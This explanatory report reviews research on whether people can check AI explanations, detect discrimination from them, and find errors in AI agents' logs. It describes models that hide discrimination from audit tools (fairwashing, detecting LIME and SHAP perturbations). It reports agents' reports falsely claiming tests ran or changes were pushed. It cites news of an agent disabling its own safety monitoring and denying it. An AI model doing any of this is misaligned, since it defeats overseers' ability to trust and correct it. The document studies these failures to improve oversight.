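Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which doesn't show whether the answer is right. Suppose an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects. The highlight may accurately show what influenced the model. But the review ends by calling the film terrible, and a reader would have to read all of it to find that out, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. By contrast, if the question is where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to check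 the answer.

Fok and Weld list 29 tests of whether people with an AI and its explanations did better than either the people or the AI alone. The combination did better in all five tests where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the combination also did better when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. One of the three was the only test on the list that used similar past cases as the explanation, so the list does not show that such cases help.

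Fok and Weld found this pattern by classifying the explanations after the results had appeared, so experiments designed to test the idea are stronger evidence. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five such experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its route went through a wall.

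Vasconcelos and colleagues assume that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they could gain. Suppose people earn 50 cents for each maze they solve correctly. If they always agree with an AI that is right 80% of the time, they earn an average of 40 cents per maze. Checking could add at most 10 cents, so it is worthwhile only for someone willing to make the effort for less than that. If a correct answer earns 1 cent, checking can add at most a fifth of a cent.

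Their results mostly fit this account:

- Highlighting the AI's route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but not in small or medium ones, where solving the maze took less effort.
- Describing the same route in words ("left, up, right") led to more overreliance than highlighting it, and was no better than giving no explanation.
- People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent.
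- When the highlighted route changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.

The second result is particularly relevant to decision records. The written directions and the highlighted route contained the same information, and either one was enough to prove the AI wrong, but people used that information only when the layout made it easy to use.

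The account also fits much of the other evidence. A formula for apartment prices does not make it easier to find out what an apartment is worth, and a paragraph about a stranger's education and job does not let anyone verify his income. The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment did let people check the answers, and they reduced agreement with wrong ones. In a smaller study they ran first, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. On 11 occasions, someone gave the right answer although ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and on 7 of those the person had checked sources.

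But sources help only people who open them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people took the mere presence of citations, or a fluent style, as a sign of accuracy.

Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether people can use it to verify the answer. An AI could find an answer one way and justify it another, and the justification would still be useful if a reader could confirm it. Their conclusion is reasonable for detecting errors but not misconduct. If the bank had secretly used Dana's medical records, a sound and checkable argument that she could not afford the loan would conceal their use.

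The effort of checking also depends on who is doing it. Dana needs only a few seconds to see that "three missed payments" is wrong, while an official who has never met her would have to contact the lender. She also has more to lose from a mistake than the official does, which should make her more willing to check. Maria was in the same position with HMRC's letter. None of the experiments described here tested whether people notice a false statement in an explanation of a decision about themselves, so the results may underestimate how much a simple list of facts would help someone like Dana.

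The maze experiments may overestimate how much explanations help in other cases, because their explanations always contained visible proof of the AI's mistake. A bank's model can make a bad decision for reasons that look sensible, and an explanation of that decision would contain no such proof.

### Explanations that inform nobody

The effort of checking explains why many explanations do not help, but it does not fully explain why people in several of the experiments accepted more wrong answers with an explanation than without one. If effort were the only factor, an explanation that made checking no easier should have no effect.

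One possible reason is that people trust a decision more simply because it comes with an explanation. A bank might write, "We refused your application because it did not meet our lending criteria," which looks like a reason but only repeats that the bank refused. Fok and Weld cite research in which explanations increased trust whatever their quality. Palod and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Sharma and others in which people found responses with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as responses with genuine ones when they saw them separately.

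Explanations do not always lead people to accept more wrong answers. The written directions through the maze were too tedious to be of much practical use, but people who saw them did not accept more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. A list of turns may be less persuasive than a paragraph of reasons. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also tried to remove anything that might affect trust, and participants had practised with the AI and seen some of its mistakes.

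People may also believe they understand a decision better than they do, which psychologists call an illusion of understanding. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the arguments in favour but only 57% of the full reasoning traces. A different model wrote the arguments after the answer existed, so they could not have helped produce it.

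The answers for the full traces are revealing in another way:

| Participant's view of the reasoning trace | Answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 87% | 56% |
| Not helpful | 36% | 67% |

Participants gave this rating after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right. But most of the answers whose traces they found unhelpful were wrong, which suggests that a confusing trace can be a useful warning. Summaries seem to have weakened this warning, since only 58% of participants' judgements were right when they found the summary unhelpful.

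If that is correct, tidying up an explanation could make errors harder to notice. Suppose the bank's notes on Dana say in one place that she has missed three payments and in another that she has always paid on time. A reader who sees both statements has reason to ask questions. A language model told to turn the notes into a clear letter might well drop one of the statements.

### Making people commit to an answer first

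People are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own, a tendency called anchoring. Some designs therefore use "cognitive forcing" to make people think first, for example by asking for their answer before showing the AI's or by delaying the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two main approaches to reducing overreliance: encouraging people to consider the evidence themselves, as cognitive forcing does, and showing how certain the model is.

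The best-known test is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, forcing people to think made them accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones, so the effect seems to be at least partly general scepticism. Participants also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an agency that chose a design by asking users which they preferred would probably pick the wrong one.

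The apartment experiments provide some indirect evidence. In the third one, 1,000 people estimated the price of every apartment before they knew a model would be involved. Those who then saw the model's formula were better at correcting its mistakes than participants in the first two experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who had already looked at the apartment on its own were more likely to notice its odd layout. But this compares separate experiments, which also differed in how much practice people had, so the first estimate may not be the cause.

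Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's answer takes time and effort, and Fok and Weld note that it can also make them less satisfied. An official with hundreds of cases might type in anything just to see the AI's answer. Someone who has committed to a wrong answer may defend it when the AI is right. The requirement is easier to justify when people have a reasonable chance of getting the answer right on their own. The exam problems that Palod and colleagues used were too hard for most participants, so a first guess would have been of little use.

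Asking Dana for the facts before showing her what the bank has on file might be more useful than asking her whether she deserves the loan, since she will form an opinion on that without being prompted. If she writes that she has missed no payments and the next page shows three, the mistake is hard to overlook. HMRC could similarly have asked Maria what date she came home before telling her what its records showed. Such a form would have to ask only about the few facts that determined the decision, because another questionnaire as long as HMRC's would make checking more work.

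## Can one person detect discrimination or deception from the explanation they are given?

One person cannot detect discrimination or deception from the explanation they are given if the organisation is determined to hide it. An organisation that decides on a forbidden ground, such as nationality, can always find another reason that fits that one decision. Even when the explanation contains a clue, many readers miss it unless it is something as obvious as the applicant's gender. People have a better chance when they compare cases, because the reasons given to different people may contradict each other.

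For *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues held workshops with 60 members of the public in four countries. Participants saw explanations as a way to catch errors and expose discrimination, for example when software screens job applicants.

A person can miss discrimination because they don't recognise the evidence in an explanation or because the explanation leaves it out. Suppose a bank's model marks down graduates of women's colleges. If the bank's letter tells an applicant that her college lowered her score, she still has to realise what the marked-down colleges have in common. If the letter mentions only her income, an expert reading it would do no better than she would.

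### A true reason that hides the real one

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare the organisation to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. He gives each of them a false reason, such as that the club does not allow white shoes. The person is wearing white shoes and cannot see what shoes the people inside are wearing.

Their argument applies to any yes-or-no decision. Suppose a bank's model uses income, debts and nationality, and secretly requires a higher income from foreigners.

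| | Leila | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Income | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| Debts | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Nationality | Foreign | British |
| Decision | Refused | Approved |
| Reason in the letter | Your income of £30,000 is too low | Your income of £30,000 is high enough |

The bank writes these letters in four steps:

1. It runs its real model on Leila's application, including her nationality, and refuses her.
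2. It looks for a second rule that ignores nationality but would also refuse her. "Approve anyone who earns at least £35,000" will do.
3. It explains the second rule to Leila as if that rule had produced the decision.
4. It does the same for Ruth, but with the rule "approve anyone who earns at least £25,000".

Leila can check that she earns £30,000 and that "too low" is consistent with a refusal. But she cannot tell from the bank's explanation whether it refuses everyone on £30,000, because a bank that required £35,000 of all its customers would have sent her exactly the same letter.

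The bank can always find a rule that ignores nationality and still refuses Leila. If it found nothing better, it could use one that refuses only people with her exact income and debts. That rule would sound absurd in a letter, but the bank has many others to choose from. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that, for any single yes-or-no decision, half of all possible rules that ignore nationality would produce it.

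The deception fails once Leila and Ruth compare letters, because a rule that uses only income and debts cannot approve one person with an income of £30,000 and debts of £5,000 and refuse another with the same figures. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such cases an incoherent pair. They prove that a model produces no incoherent pairs if it ignores the forbidden factors, and that at least one is possible if it uses them. But the two people in that pair may never both apply.

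### What the argument assumes

The proof assumes that Leila sees only her own decision and cannot apply again with a different nationality. It also assumes that the bank can choose its explanation after making the decision. If the bank had published a single income threshold in advance, it could not have given Leila and Ruth incompatible reasons without breaking its own rule.

The letters contradict each other only if the two women match on every permitted factor. If Ruth had been in her job longer, the bank could say that this made the difference. Le Merrer and Trédan point out that users may not know everything a provider's model considers. So in practice, two contradictory letters show that something unmentioned affected the decisions, but not that it was nationality.

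Explanations can still reveal discrimination. An honest account of the bank's model would have shown Leila that her nationality counted against her. But a letter that does not mention nationality is no evidence that the bank ignored it.

An outside inspector with access to the model can change only the nationality on Leila's application and run it again, which Leila cannot do. Anti-discrimination groups already test nightclubs this way, by sending people who differ only in skin colour to the door.

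### How many comparisons it takes

To estimate how hard contradictions are to find, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the records of German bank customers. Each record contained 24 facts, and they treated four as forbidden: employment, sex and marital status (a single entry), age, and whether the customer was a foreigner. They swapped these four facts between customers and counted how often this changed a model's decision.

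If a share p of pairs contain a contradiction, the chance of finding at least one in n pairs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The first two rows below use their results. The third row uses an invented bank that approves 50% of British applicants and 40% of foreign applicants with the same finances, and never favours a foreign applicant over a matching British one.

| What differs within each pair | Pairs that contradict | Pairs needed for a 99% chance of finding one |
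|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| All four forbidden facts | 4.25% | 107 |
| Nationality, at the invented bank | 10% | 44 |

Le Merrer and Trédan give higher numbers for the first two rows, 2,555 and 160, but those are for a 99.9% chance. Either way, an isolated customer would struggle to run so many tests, and Le Merrer and Trédan note that a provider could limit or ban anyone who tried. Finding no contradiction also does not prove that the provider is innocent.

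These numbers also apply only if the tester can invent applications. Real customers will rarely match on all 20 of the permitted facts, so people who pool their letters will usually have to compare broadly similar cases, which requires more cases and some statistics.

### Deceiving the auditor's tools

Experts can also be fooled if they rely on explanations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews two early demonstrations. In 2019, Aïvodji and others described "fairwashing", in which a provider builds a second model that looks fair but gives nearly the same answers as its unfair one, and presents the second model as the explanation. In 2020, Slack and others attacked LIME and SHAP, two popular programs that explain a model by altering a person's data and recording how the answer changes. The altered data did not look like real people's data, so the researchers'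 discriminatory model could detect it and give harmless answers. The explanations from LIME and SHAP therefore made the model look fair.

More recent work suggests that a provider can mislead people without saying anything false. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a woman who is refused a loan. The lender truthfully tells her that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man.

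Hinns and colleagues examined whether an auditor could catch a provider that withholds every counterfactual involving sex, relationship or marital status. In their examples, the auditor has the provider's code and its stated rule for choosing between counterfactuals. If the rule is to choose the counterfactual closest to the person's real data, the auditor can see that the provider has broken it. If the rule is to change as few facts as possible, the auditor can detect a violation in none of the first ten cases and only 8 of the first 100.

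Detection is even harder because the software searches for counterfactuals partly at random, so an honest provider can get different explanations from two runs. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the explanations that avoided the sensitive facts changed fewer facts on average than the unrestricted ones, so they looked better by the provider's own standard. An auditor who reproduces an explanation exactly still cannot know whether the provider generated and discarded others first. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the whole procedure in advance, including the random starting points.

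They also consider people who pool their explanations but know nothing about how the provider produced them. Such a group has almost no chance of proving that the provider chose explanations selectively. But its members could still discover that similar people received different decisions, which matters more for most of them.

### Unmentioned reasons without a plan to deceive

A language model can produce letters like Leila's and Ruth's without anyone intending it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models released in 2025 decide on job, loan and university applications. They used software to write two versions of each application that differed in one respect, then checked whether the decision changed and whether the model gave that difference as a reason.

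One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other. It explained the refusal by calling the applicant's debts an insurmountable problem, and the approval by saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither answer cited religion.

Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, only 12% of the model's answers cited religion. A refused applicant with real debts would have found the stated reason plausible. The researchers could find the pattern only because they had thousands of matched pairs. A few dozen would probably not have been enough to detect an effect this small.

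### What readers treat as a sign of unfairness

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether a misleading explanation could win people's trust. They asked law students which facts a model should and should not use to predict whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. The students most objected to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

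Next, 41 of the students saw either the model or one of three simplified explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to use it.

| What students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9% |
| First explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Second explanation | No | No | 70% |
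| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

All three explanations predicted the model's answers at least 97% of the time. An explanation can be this accurate without mentioning race if it uses other facts that are closely enough correlated with race. Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9% and 88% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The students who trusted the model saw nothing to suggest that it used race, so their trust was not careless. Six other students could question the software, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. Six people are weak evidence, but their questions gave them the kind of comparison that Leila lacks.

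People react when an explanation shows a sensitive factor, but this does not help them find the wrong decisions. In Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, 600 lay people read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer for each biography. Six of its recommendations were wrong, and all six followed gender stereotypes, labelling women professors as teachers and men teachers as professors.

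Some participants saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "research", while others saw words associated with gender, such as "she" or "husband". The highlights came from two models, but the researchers had chosen biographies on which both models made the same recommendations.

| Highlighted words | Average fairness rating, 1 to 5 | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not asked | 59.5% |
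| Related to the job | 3.53 | 56.9% |
| Associated with gender | 2.54 | 58.0% |

Participants rated the model that used gendered words as much less fair, although it made exactly the same mistakes about the same people. That is reasonable if they objected to the use of gender itself, but it did not help them detect errors, since the differences in accuracy were not significant. In the terms used for jurors, people who saw gendered words became more sceptical but not more discerning. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that they rejected more recommendations, by 4.5 percentage points, but rejected right ones as well as wrong ones.

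Their scepticism did make the errors more equal between women and men. Without highlights, participants mistook women professors for teachers 19 percentage points more often than men professors. Highlighting gendered words reduced the gap to 10 points, partly because participants made more mistakes about men. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap. An organisation that wanted its model to seem fair could therefore highlight job-related words, and its staff might then correct fewer stereotyped errors.

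Readers can miss a factor even when it is not hidden. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, gave people loan applications and predictions from a model that was biased against women. One version of the model used gender directly, and the other used the applicant's university and marked down women's colleges. The explanation showed how much each fact had raised or lowered the prediction.

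Explanations helped people notice the bias when the list included gender, but not when it included only the university. In both cases, people who saw explanations accepted the biased predictions more often, even if they had noticed something unfair. In the university version, more participants recognised the bias when the researchers told them that the model favoured men and which universities were mostly for women. Participants who were told this also gave women more favourable predictions.

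"Your university lowered your score" is a complete and faithful explanation, but few applicants would recognise it as discrimination. They would learn more from the approval rates for men and women. McAuliff and Duckworth's mock jurors had a similar difficulty, since they knew the facts about a flawed study but apparently not why those facts mattered.

People also disagree about what is fair. In *Explaining Models* (2019), explanations that compared a defendant with identical past cases got the lowest fairness ratings. Some participants thought it fair to compare people with similar histories, but another asked whether anyone is really identical "if more things considered". A low rating may therefore reflect dislike of the method rather than a fault in the decision.

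### What groups of ordinary users have found

In 2020, Twitter users suspected that the site's software for cropping photos preferred white faces. They posted tall images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, swapped the positions and compared the previews. Twitter analysed the software the next year, found a small bias in favour of white faces, and largely stopped cropping photos automatically. Users did not need an explanation of the software to detect the bias, because anyone could repeat the test and see the result.

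Researchers have studied many such user audits. According to *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), users sometimes find problems that expert auditors miss. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) gives the example of stereotyped portrayals of non-Western cultures, which people from those cultures are well placed to recognise.

The evidence is encouraging but limited. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes earlier user audits as mainly small case studies in which it was hard to combine people's reports and get anyone to act on them. It proposes a permanent system for collecting individual reports and looking for patterns in them. Patterns are harder to find in personalised systems, because two users may get different answers for many harmless reasons.

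A provider may behave differently when it knows an auditor is watching, which gives reports from real users an advantage over tests by officials. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that regulation and publicity give a platform a reason only to appear fair. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) cites a 2025 proposal by Le Merrer, Trédan and others for "two-source audits", in which an auditor checks what a platform reports against data from elsewhere. Real users could supply that data. According to *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025), the fake accounts used in some audits may not resemble real people closely enough for the results to apply to real people. Reports from real users avoid this problem.

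Benefit claimants and loan applicants are in a much weaker position than Twitter's users because they cannot resubmit their case with one fact changed or see anyone else's result. Sharing their letters would also reveal private information, so Le Merrer and Trédan regard anonymity as crucial for any pool of users' data. Journalists can sometimes collect the cases. One family's letter from HMRC about a missing return flight looks like an isolated mistake, but The Detail spoke to several families in Northern Ireland and found that they had travelled through Dublin.

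That comparison worked because the families had a mistake in common. Discrimination is harder to find this way, because a group of only people the bank refused cannot contain a contradictory pair. Leila needs to see Ruth's letter, but Ruth got her loan, so she has no reason to complain.

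## Can people find errors and misconduct in the log of an AI agent?

People who check an AI agent's work miss many of its mistakes, and they are often confident when they miss them. In the main experiments, participants caught about 40% to 55% of wrong answers and hidden faults, although they all worked in technology or could program. Better layouts save time, but there is little evidence that they help people decide whether the agent was wrong. Researchers have hardly tested whether readers notice misconduct, such as an action the agent had no permission to take.

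### The log of a simple task

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an AI agent operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. The family had two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, and planned four visits a year.

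The log below is a shortened illustration with invented prices. It has the same kinds of entries as Magentic-UI's logs and contains two faults that occurred in the study.

| Line | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How much will we save with annual passes if we visit four times? | User |
| 2 | Plan: find ticket prices, find pass prices, compare them | Agent |
| 3 | Opened the aquarium's ticket page | Software record |
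| 4 | Screenshot: adult $40, under 4 free, box for Washington residents not ticked | Software record |
| 5 | I can't find a price for the five-year-old, so I will estimate $30 | Agent |
| 6 | Summary of first step: collected ticket prices for the whole family | Agent |
| 7 | Screenshot of membership page: family pass $280 | Software record |
| 8 | Calculation: 4 × (40 + 40 + 30) − 280 = 160 | Software record |
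| 9 | Final answer: you will save $160 | Agent |

The guess is explicit only in line 5. The summary in line 6 leaves it out, and the arithmetic in line 8 is correct, so checking the sum would not reveal it. The other fault is even easier to miss. Washington residents pay a different price, and the only sign that the agent assumed the family lived elsewhere is an unticked box in a screenshot.

The agent's log entries can also be false. In another task, a participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

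### Three studies of web tasks

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who were somewhat familiar with AI agents. In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could watch it, correct it and read its log. The final result was wrong in 10 of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes and 1 of 9 pizza orders.

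In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent guessed the child's price. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two people in the study learned of the assumption about residency. Magentic-UI happened to ask one of them about it, and the other was watching the screen at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

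Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, and several opened the log only if something in the answer seemed odd. This is a sensible way to save time, but it can miss errors when the answer looks plausible, as a saving of $160 does. Newer agents would probably get more of these tasks right, but that would not make the remaining errors easier to see.

In the second study, participants no longer ran the agent. They saw finished tasks and said whether each answer was correct. Besides the full log, they had one of three summaries, which the researchers had made by hand:

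- a flowchart of the agent's main actions
- a short text justifying the answer, with citations that opened the relevant screenshots
- a list of requirements the answer had to meet, with the assumptions the agent had made.

For the aquarium task, the list could include the requirement that the total cover all four people and the assumption that none of them lives in Washington.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
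|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8.7 minutes |

For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response. People who saw the list caught the most wrong answers without rejecting any right ones, so the list did not just make them more suspicious. However, each kind of summary came with its own three tasks, and the tasks with the list may have been easier. Participants also spent longer on those tasks.

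The flowchart may have done poorly because an agent can follow reasonable steps and still give a wrong answer. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. In the aquarium task, looking up ticket and pass prices and comparing them is a good method, but a chart of those steps would not show that the agent had made up one of the prices.

The list could also show what the agent had failed to do, because each requirement had its own line even if the agent had skipped it. One participant ranked the list first because only it showed what the agent could not find.

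For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the full log. Readers could click a requirement to go to the relevant text and screenshot. A coloured mark showed whether the agent had met the requirement, contradicted it or left it unresolved. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old layout and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Old layout | New layout |
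|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 73% (35 of 48) | 77% (37 of 48) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching an error, 1 to 7 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when missing an error, 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new layout did not help participants catch any more wrong answers, according to counts calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people rejected with the old layout but accepted with the new one.

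With so few participants, the time saved could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence when people missed errors is only just statistically significant. If that rise is real, it is a serious drawback, because people who used the new layout were about as confident in the wrong answers they accepted as in the right ones, so their confidence gave them no reason to look again.

The green ticks may be partly to blame, because the researchers marked requirements according to the agent's log. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the reader saw a tick next to it. A real product that generated the list automatically could also repeat the agent's mistakes.

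Participants could also search the web, and many redid the task themselves. This may have hidden differences between the layouts. Several participants said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life.

### Code that passes its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) tested how well people check an agent's finished work when nothing appears to be wrong. All 36 participants knew at least the basics of the programming language Python. In each of six tasks, a coding agent wrote a short piece of code, and participants could read it, run it, change it or ask the agent about it before handing it in.

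In two of the tasks, the code was correct. In two others, it failed a set of automatic tests, and a comment explained why. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

For example, one program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

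Participants fixed 28% (10 of 36) of silent defects in the first round of three tasks. After seeing how well their solutions had worked, they fixed 51% (18 of 35) in the second round. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks with a silent defect:

| What participants did | Number of tasks |
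|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects in other ways. The biggest drop was between the first two rows, because many people did only general checks, such as rerunning the same example or asking the agent to review its own code. In five tasks, participants produced a result that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. McAuliff and Duckworth's mock jurors had similar trouble with flawed studies.

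Participants rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a defect (34 of 43). The time they took was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

Programming skill seemed to matter a great deal. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Regular users of AI agents did no better than other participants. Lay overseers would do worse than the beginners on tasks like these, since most people cannot read code.

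People were also more alert just after the agent had visibly failed. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence that alertness fades so quickly.

The overall results depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the billing defects but 8% of the defects in another task.

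### Finding the lines that matter

A log often contains the evidence a reader needs to find an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. The typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run, so a person who starts from a wrong final answer may have to go back a long way to find its cause.

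*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 logs of agents using the web. The logs had 12 steps on average, of which only 3 were needed to check the agent's answer. The rest were mostly scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches. A list of links to sources is shorter than a log, but a link may open a page without the filters or search terms the agent used.

HANSEL, the paper's tool, picks out the relevant pages and reopens them as the agent saw them. If the agent searched for apartments in the wrong city, the reader can see the city in the search box, change it and get the right results. In a study with 14 people, those who completed a task correctly did so faster and with less effort when they used the tool. Because that comparison covers only correctly completed tasks, we can learn little from it about how many errors people missed. The tool also left out about one in seven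 of the pages that human annotators considered necessary, and a reader could not tell which ones.

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a much larger improvement from a new layout. Its system, VibeTrace, draws a coding agent's actions as a chart and shows failed ones in red. Twenty people who had used coding agents answered multiple-choice questions about ten logs, such as where an error occurred or what caused it. They got 95% right with the chart and 76% with the ordinary text log, and they took less than half as long with the chart.

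Flowcharts did poorly in the aquarium researchers' second study, perhaps because the task was different. Its participants had to decide whether anything was wrong at all, while VibeTrace's users answered specific questions about what had happened. Red marks also show only the failures that the software has recognised. An agent that guesses a ticket price has not failed at any action, so its chart would have no red marks.

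A good chart helps only people who open it. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. According to Mitchell and colleagues, these developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment often made the same assumption about tests and were wrong.

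### The agent's own account of its work

An agent's final report is quicker to read than its log, but the agent writes the report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with software records from 5,851 real coding sessions. In a typical session, the agent took 59 actions and made four claims about them in its report. On average, the reports mentioned about 9% of the actions.

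The researchers also gave each report to a language model and asked it to work out what kinds of action the agent had taken. The model identified only about a fifth of them. The researchers used this result to estimate how much a reader could learn from the report, but they did not test how well people understand the reports.

Leaving out most actions is not a fault in itself, because a report that listed everything would be as long as the log. False claims are a bigger problem. These three come from the study:

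| Claim in the agent's report | What the software recorded |
|---|---|
| All tests pass | The agent searched through the test files but never ran a test |
| Pushed changes to remote | The agent edited files and checked their status but never uploaded them |
| Created PR #117 (a request to merge new code) | The agent looked at existing test results and files but never created a request |

One of the claims could still be true, since the tests might well have passed if the agent had run them. But the reader cannot tell from the report which results the agent observed and which it only expected.

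Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action for 63 of them. All 99 came from the claims that simple text matching could not settle, so the study does not establish how common unsupported claims are. A language model that checked the same 99 accepted 37 of the 63 unsupported claims. A person who asks a second AI to check the first one's report could therefore get too favourable an answer, although this result comes from only one model and one set of instructions.

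When an agent followed its original plan, its report matched the record of its actions. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead. Agents abandoned more than a quarter of their planned steps on average. A developer who read the plan and the report could therefore find that they matched, even though the agent had done something else. The comparison was rough, because it sorted everything into six broad types of action.

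Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not claim that the agents meant to mislead anyone. A false account can also concern what an overseer most needs to know. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), reported that an OpenAI agent weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it.

Sometimes the agent does not write the final answer. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one web agent, a content filter stopped the agent and the surrounding software then produced its own answer. This was plain in the log but impossible to discover from the answer.

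Software records are therefore better evidence of what an agent did than the agent's own account, but they are much harder for a lay person to read. A lay person can understand "All tests pass", but would have to know the commands to see from a list of them that no test ran. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the software could mark any claimed result for which the log contains no check. A reader might then see "All tests pass (no test run recorded)", which takes no technical knowledge to understand.

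### Do people understand a model's written reasoning?

A log may also include the model's reasoning trace, which looks like the most direct explanation of what the agent did. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which parts of a trace influenced what the model wrote next.

The researchers took reasoning that two models had written for simple maths problems. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the later sentence had depended on the one they removed. They then showed people the later sentence with four earlier ones and asked which one it depended on.

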